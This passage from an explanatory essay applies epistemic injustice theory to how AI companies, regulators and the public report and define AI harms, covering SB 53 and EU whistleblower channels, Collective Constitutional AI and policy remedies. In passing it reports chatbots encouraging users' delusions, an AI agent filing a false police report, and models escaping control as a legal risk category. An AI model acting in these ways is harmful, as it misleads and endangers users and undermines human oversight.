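| The FTC and state attorneys general | Any member of the American public | They do not have the company's logs unless they demand them |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, who must report, and the public | Covers only "critical safety incidents" |
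| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, who must report serious incidents; anyone may complain of a breach | A complaint has to concern a breach of the act, which a harm may not involve |
| Public databases of AI incidents | Anyone, in some cases | They rely heavily on news stories |
| The courts | People with a legal claim | Slow and expensive, but a judge can order a company to produce documents |

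California's SB 53 is of limited use to bereaved families because it covers deaths that result from events such as developers losing control of a model. A chatbot conversation that ended in suicide would probably not qualify. From July 2027, another state law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Outsiders could then compare referrals from year to year, but the reports would not include the number of people harmed.

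Researchers who find a flaw have somewhat different channels for reporting it. Many technology companies pay outsiders who report security vulnerabilities, such as a way to steal a user's password. OpenAI started paying for such reports in 2023 but excluded problems with what the model says, so a researcher could not earn money for showing that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion.

People who are neither users nor researchers may have to go to court. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a judge ordered the company to keep it suspended temporarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

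The industry's plans give such people little role. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, describes incident reports as typically going from companies to authorities. Its members also share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A user who has become delusional does not obviously fit any of these categories.

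The forum argues that if the definition of an incident is too broad, there will be so many reports that the important ones get missed. This is a reasonable worry about mandatory reports, since an official may have to read each one. It is a weaker reason to exclude the public, because drug regulators already collect huge numbers of unverified reports and use ratios to decide which to investigate. The forum also wants companies that must report incidents to help define what counts as one. These companies know what they can detect, but in 2025 users and their families noticed a hazard that OpenAI's standard tests did not cover.

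## Which remedies answer which wrong

A public database of harm reports, like the ones drug regulators keep, might have helped Allan Brooks, but it would not help a professor who wants to examine a model's internals. People who think the main wrong is secrecy will want AI companies to publish more, while those who think companies refuse to use their critics' concepts will expect that refusal to continue no matter how much the companies publish.

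### Four repairs

If the wrong is an unfair distribution of knowledge, the remedy is to share the missing information or produce it. OpenAI could have remedied much of the wrong in the Medicare case by emailing Services Australia in August. Information can also be shared confidentially, which defenders of company secrecy can accept more easily than publication. Liam Byrne asked for a copy of METR's report on those terms. The information has to be specific, too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether companies' safety practices are adequate.

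More information does not cure prejudice. The jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* heard the evidence about Tom Robinson's left arm and still convicted him. One remedy is to train hearers to notice their prejudices. Another is to change who judges, for example by having an AI company send disputed complaints to a panel it does not employ. The company could also remove authors' names and employers from outside reports before its staff assess them.

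People who suffer hermeneutical marginalisation need a fair part in naming and defining things. Documents from Cornell would not have given Carmita Wood the term "sexual harassment". A company could start by letting people who have reported harm help choose the categories on its complaint form, since someone in Joe's position gets stuck there.

The remedy for contributory injustice is a duty on companies to engage with critics' concepts and give reasons for rejecting them. A senior research job does not guarantee a critic this engagement, since colleagues can still refuse to use the critic's concepts. No rule can make a company listen sincerely, but if it has to give reasons, critics can challenge bad ones more easily than they could challenge silence.

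### Just hearers or just institutions?

Fricker's original remedy was for individual hearers to become more virtuous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a just hearer considers how their own social identity and the speaker's may be distorting their judgement, and corrects for it. When a speaker struggles because the right words don't exist, the hearer gives them more credibility than they would normally give such a halting explanation, and looks for other evidence. A hearer who has no time for this should keep an open mind.

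Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that systems for gathering and assessing testimony need to be just as well. Hearers can each behave innocently and still produce an injustice together. Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, sets out the three mechanisms that Anderson has in mind:

- Hearers rely on markers of credibility, such as degrees, which some groups have less chance to acquire.
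- People tend to favour members of their own group, including when deciding whom to believe.
- People who spend time together come to interpret the world in similar ways, and find outsiders harder to understand.

Anderson thinks these habits cause most of their harm when unequal groups live and work apart, so the remedy is integration, in which the groups mix as equals in all areas of life. At an AI company, this could mean putting former data workers on the team that classifies incidents, with the same authority as the engineers. Inviting them to comment once a year would not count as integration.

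Fricker and Anderson disagree less than this suggests. In *Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg, and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Fricker accepts that individual virtue is only part of the solution. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue too, because citizens who cannot get a fair hearing cannot contest wrongful treatment and so are not politically free. Anderson's approach seems more practical for AI companies, because a support worker with hundreds of messages to answer has little time to hear each one fairly, however well-meaning, and cannot add a category to the form.

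But institutional rules also depend on the people who apply them. *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* (Christman 2012) points out that resentment among white Americans has made affirmative action less effective. Similarly, staff who see a duty to answer critics as a nuisance can meet it with form letters. Christman also notes that hearers cannot tell in advance whether someone they fail to understand lacks the right concepts or is just pleading for special treatment. A company would therefore have to let people into the discussion before it knew whether their complaints were sound.

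Schlüter objects to Anderson that pursuing integration can mean overlooking the value of separate spaces, where marginalised people develop ideas away from those with power over them. The women in Lin Farley's group, for example, might have spoken less freely if Cornell's managers had been in the room. Data workers may likewise need their own association as well as a place on the company's team.

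### Removing the need to explain

All these remedies try to help people make themselves understood. Clanchy (2026), in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, asks why they have to. Hermeneutical gatekeeping is Clanchy's term for cases where someone controls a good that people need and grants it only to those who first make something about themselves intelligible. Wood needed the benefits official to understand her only because New York refused unemployment benefits to people who had left their jobs entirely voluntarily. With a generous universal basic income, she would have had money to live on whether or not the official understood her.

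The proposal responds to the philosopher David Ludwig's worry that attention to epistemic justice can distract from material justice. Powerful people who have to concede something may prefer to offer recognition rather than money, because they give up less by doing so. An AI company could similarly thank its critics and change nothing. Clanchy replies that the two kinds of justice often go together, because people who cannot make themselves understood also lose income, asylum or medical care.

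Unlike remedies that rely on listening, removing the gate works even when the gatekeeper refuses to listen. In Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a disability benefit. The assessor asks whether he can lift his arms and dial a telephone but will not hear his explanation of why he still cannot work, so a better vocabulary would not have helped him.

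A contractor could apply this idea by giving everyone who labels violent material regular breaks and free counselling, without asking anyone to prove trauma. The supervisor's assumptions about who can be traumatised would then matter much less. An AI company could also let any user switch off a chatbot's memory or flattering style without giving a reason.

But Clanchy accepts that some gates have to stay. Victims of sexual harassment who want legal redress, and families who want compensation for a death, have to explain what happened, because a court cannot grant redress to everybody. Removing a gate also usually requires the consent of whoever controls it, so Clanchy suggests that people can sometimes go round it, for instance by getting money from a local mutual aid group. People can get counselling this way, but not a company's internal records, which nobody else has.

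### Seven kinds of policy

Ezell and Bucknall, who described the four ways in which AI developers can control information about risk, also list seven kinds of policy to counter them. Here they are with an illustration of each and the wrong it would mainly repair:

| Policy | Illustration | Wrong it would mainly repair |
|---|---|---|
| Improve scientific oversight | Fund research that companies cannot steer | Unfair distribution, where research is missing or distorted |
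| Alter liability and immunity rules | Make companies pay for hazards they should have investigated | Unfair distribution, by giving companies a reason to look |
| Externalise risk assessments | Let a regulator choose the evaluators | Unfair distribution, and excess credibility for insiders |
| Limit confidentiality protections | Cancel agreements that stop former staff from criticising | Unfair distribution, and excess credibility for those still free to talk |
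| Protect people who report risks | Forbid companies to punish whistleblowers | Unfair distribution |
| Expand legal privileges | Keep candid internal safety reviews out of court | Ignorance inside the company |
| Mandate experimentation | Require a study when there are signs of a specific danger | Knowledge that nobody produced |

Nearly all of these deal with facts, which is reasonable for a scheme about evidence of risk, but none directly gives the public a part in making concepts or obliges a company to answer its critics. Scientific oversight comes closest, because independent fieldwork can produce new concepts, as Arlie Hochschild's did. Such oversight may also be urgent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that industry is already manipulating research on information technology and that existing safeguards are inadequate.

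The policies can also conflict. If courts could not see a company's internal safety reviews, engineers might be more willing to record their worries about a model, and their managers would learn more. But a family like the Raines would lose access to the document that could best show what the company knew. A legislature could limit the damage by protecting the engineers' opinions but not their test results.

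Liability lawsuits can reveal facts even when they have another aim. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's unfair competition law. It lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a court order rather than compensation, but they could demand internal documents if the case goes ahead.

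### Whistleblower laws in 2026

Two of the largest legal changes concern whistleblowers. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee in California can now report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with legal protection against retaliation. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter.

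Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An employee who thought a chatbot was contributing to suicides one at a time could not report this as a catastrophic risk, however many people died. California's older whistleblower law would still protect the employee if they reasonably believed the company was breaking another law.

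SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering both contractors and third parties. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer. However, a whistleblower can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more.

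The EU's channel is open to more people. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report a breach of the AI Act anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions without giving a name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office runs the tool and promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and, normally, to report what it has done within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, the EU's legal protection against retaliation did not automatically cover these reports, so whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

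Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a case that began with a report under these rules. That is weak evidence that nobody has made such a report, since reports are confidential and the European protection is only four months old. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, which should give a better idea of how many reports are made there.

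Outsiders have already used another part of SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project did not need a leak to make this accusation, because anyone can compare a company's published promises with what it later publishes.

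*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while letting government bodies check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws help most with the unfair distribution of knowledge. A whistleblower can tell an official that a test result exists, but the official may still trust outsiders too little, and the company may use poor concepts to interpret the result.

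### When the public wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They chose people to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. Participants voted on proposed rules through an online platform called Polis and could add their own. They produced more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

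Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype, and the two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

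The exercise also had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had taken a principle on respect for disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution of its Claude models. Its own staff had not included that principle, so this is modest evidence that wider participation can supply principles a company leaves out.

Still, Anthropic made the final decisions about how to merge similar statements, how to reword them for training, and which results to use in its products. The participants were a cross-section of Americans, not people whom AI had harmed, and nobody asked them what should count as a defect or an incident. They therefore helped make rules but had little part in defining risks. To go further, a company could ask people who have reported harm to write the categories for its incident reports, and agree in advance to publish a reason for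 every category it rejects.

Public bodies can also take the final say away from companies, but that does not necessarily give it to the public. The EU's AI Act has an Advisory Forum with commercial and non-commercial members. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. Its members can advise the Commission but not overrule it, and the forum is too new for anyone to judge its influence.

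### Unpaid work and false reports

Participation takes time, often from people who have little to spare. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) describes how privileged people pressure marginalised people into explaining their own oppression. The work is usually unpaid and distressing, and the listener often ignores the explanation. Refusing carries risks too. In one of Berenstain's examples, a stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, and Amina tells the stranger to stop. A white acquaintance then asks Amina why she was so rude. She can teach him about racism, or decline and risk looking angry and unreasonable.

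A data worker whom a company invites to describe the effects of violent material could be in the same position, unlike a well-paid lawyer who reports a fault in a chatbot, because a contractor might see the worker's refusal as disloyal. To avoid exploiting people, a company should pay them, let them refuse without consequences, and first read what they have already written. The Kenyan workers, for example, had already told their story to a magazine and petitioned parliament. Even paid work takes energy that people could have spent on their own projects, and those who depend on a company's fees may criticise it less.

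Easier reporting will also bring more mistaken and malicious reports. Suppose a channel that requires names receives 20 reports, 10 of them correct, and an anonymous channel would receive 100, 25 of them correct. Investigators would have to check 80 more reports to find 15 more real problems. That is clearly worthwhile if the problems could kill people, but perhaps not if they concern late refunds.

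The EU lets whistleblowers report anonymously. Businesses that build on another company's model have to identify themselves when they complain, so that officials can assess the complaint properly, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. This difference makes sense because a business can usually identify itself safely, while an employee who does so may lose a job. The whistleblower tool's anonymous inbox also lets investigators limit the harm from false reports by asking for details that only a real witness would know.

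### A company that publishes everything and answers nobody

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that transparency begins with requiring industry to publish information. Suppose an AI company goes well beyond any such requirement and publishes all its safety results, including the bad ones, but never answers critics or complainants.

If a company published its test results, most of the complaint about unfair distribution would disappear. Outside researchers could check the company's conclusions, and officials would not have to ask for confidential copies. But the company would have nothing to publish about hazards it had never tested for. Ordinary users might also be unable to understand thousands of pages of results, and on Kurtulmuş's account they have a real opportunity to learn only if the information reaches them in a form they can use.

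Whether testimonial injustice remains depends on why the company is silent. A company that answers nobody may be rude without being prejudiced. If it ignores people who report delusions because it assumes they are irrational, it still wrongs them, even if it publishes its test results. Publication would help them persuade others, though, because a journalist could compare a user's story with the results and might find that the two agree.

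Publishing test results could leave hermeneutical injustice almost unchanged. In early 2025 OpenAI's standard tests did not cover emotional reliance on a chatbot, so Allan Brooks would have learned very little about what was happening to him even if the company had published every result. Researchers might eventually find a pattern in the data and name it. Until then, a person whose complaint fits none of the company's categories would be no better off than Joe was when he phoned the police.

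The company could also still commit contributory injustice. Its silence does not prove that it has refused a concept, since its engineers may have read the critics and quietly adopted their ideas. But Pohlhaus thinks people learn a concept partly by being corrected by those who use it, and nobody can correct a company that never says how it understands the concept. If the company has rejected the concept, critics cannot find out whether it had a good reason.

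The company need not write a long individual reply to everyone who contacts it. SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report a catastrophic danger. A company could send the same updates to any user who reports serious harm and includes a saved conversation. It could answer critics by publishing one reply to each objection that several of them share.
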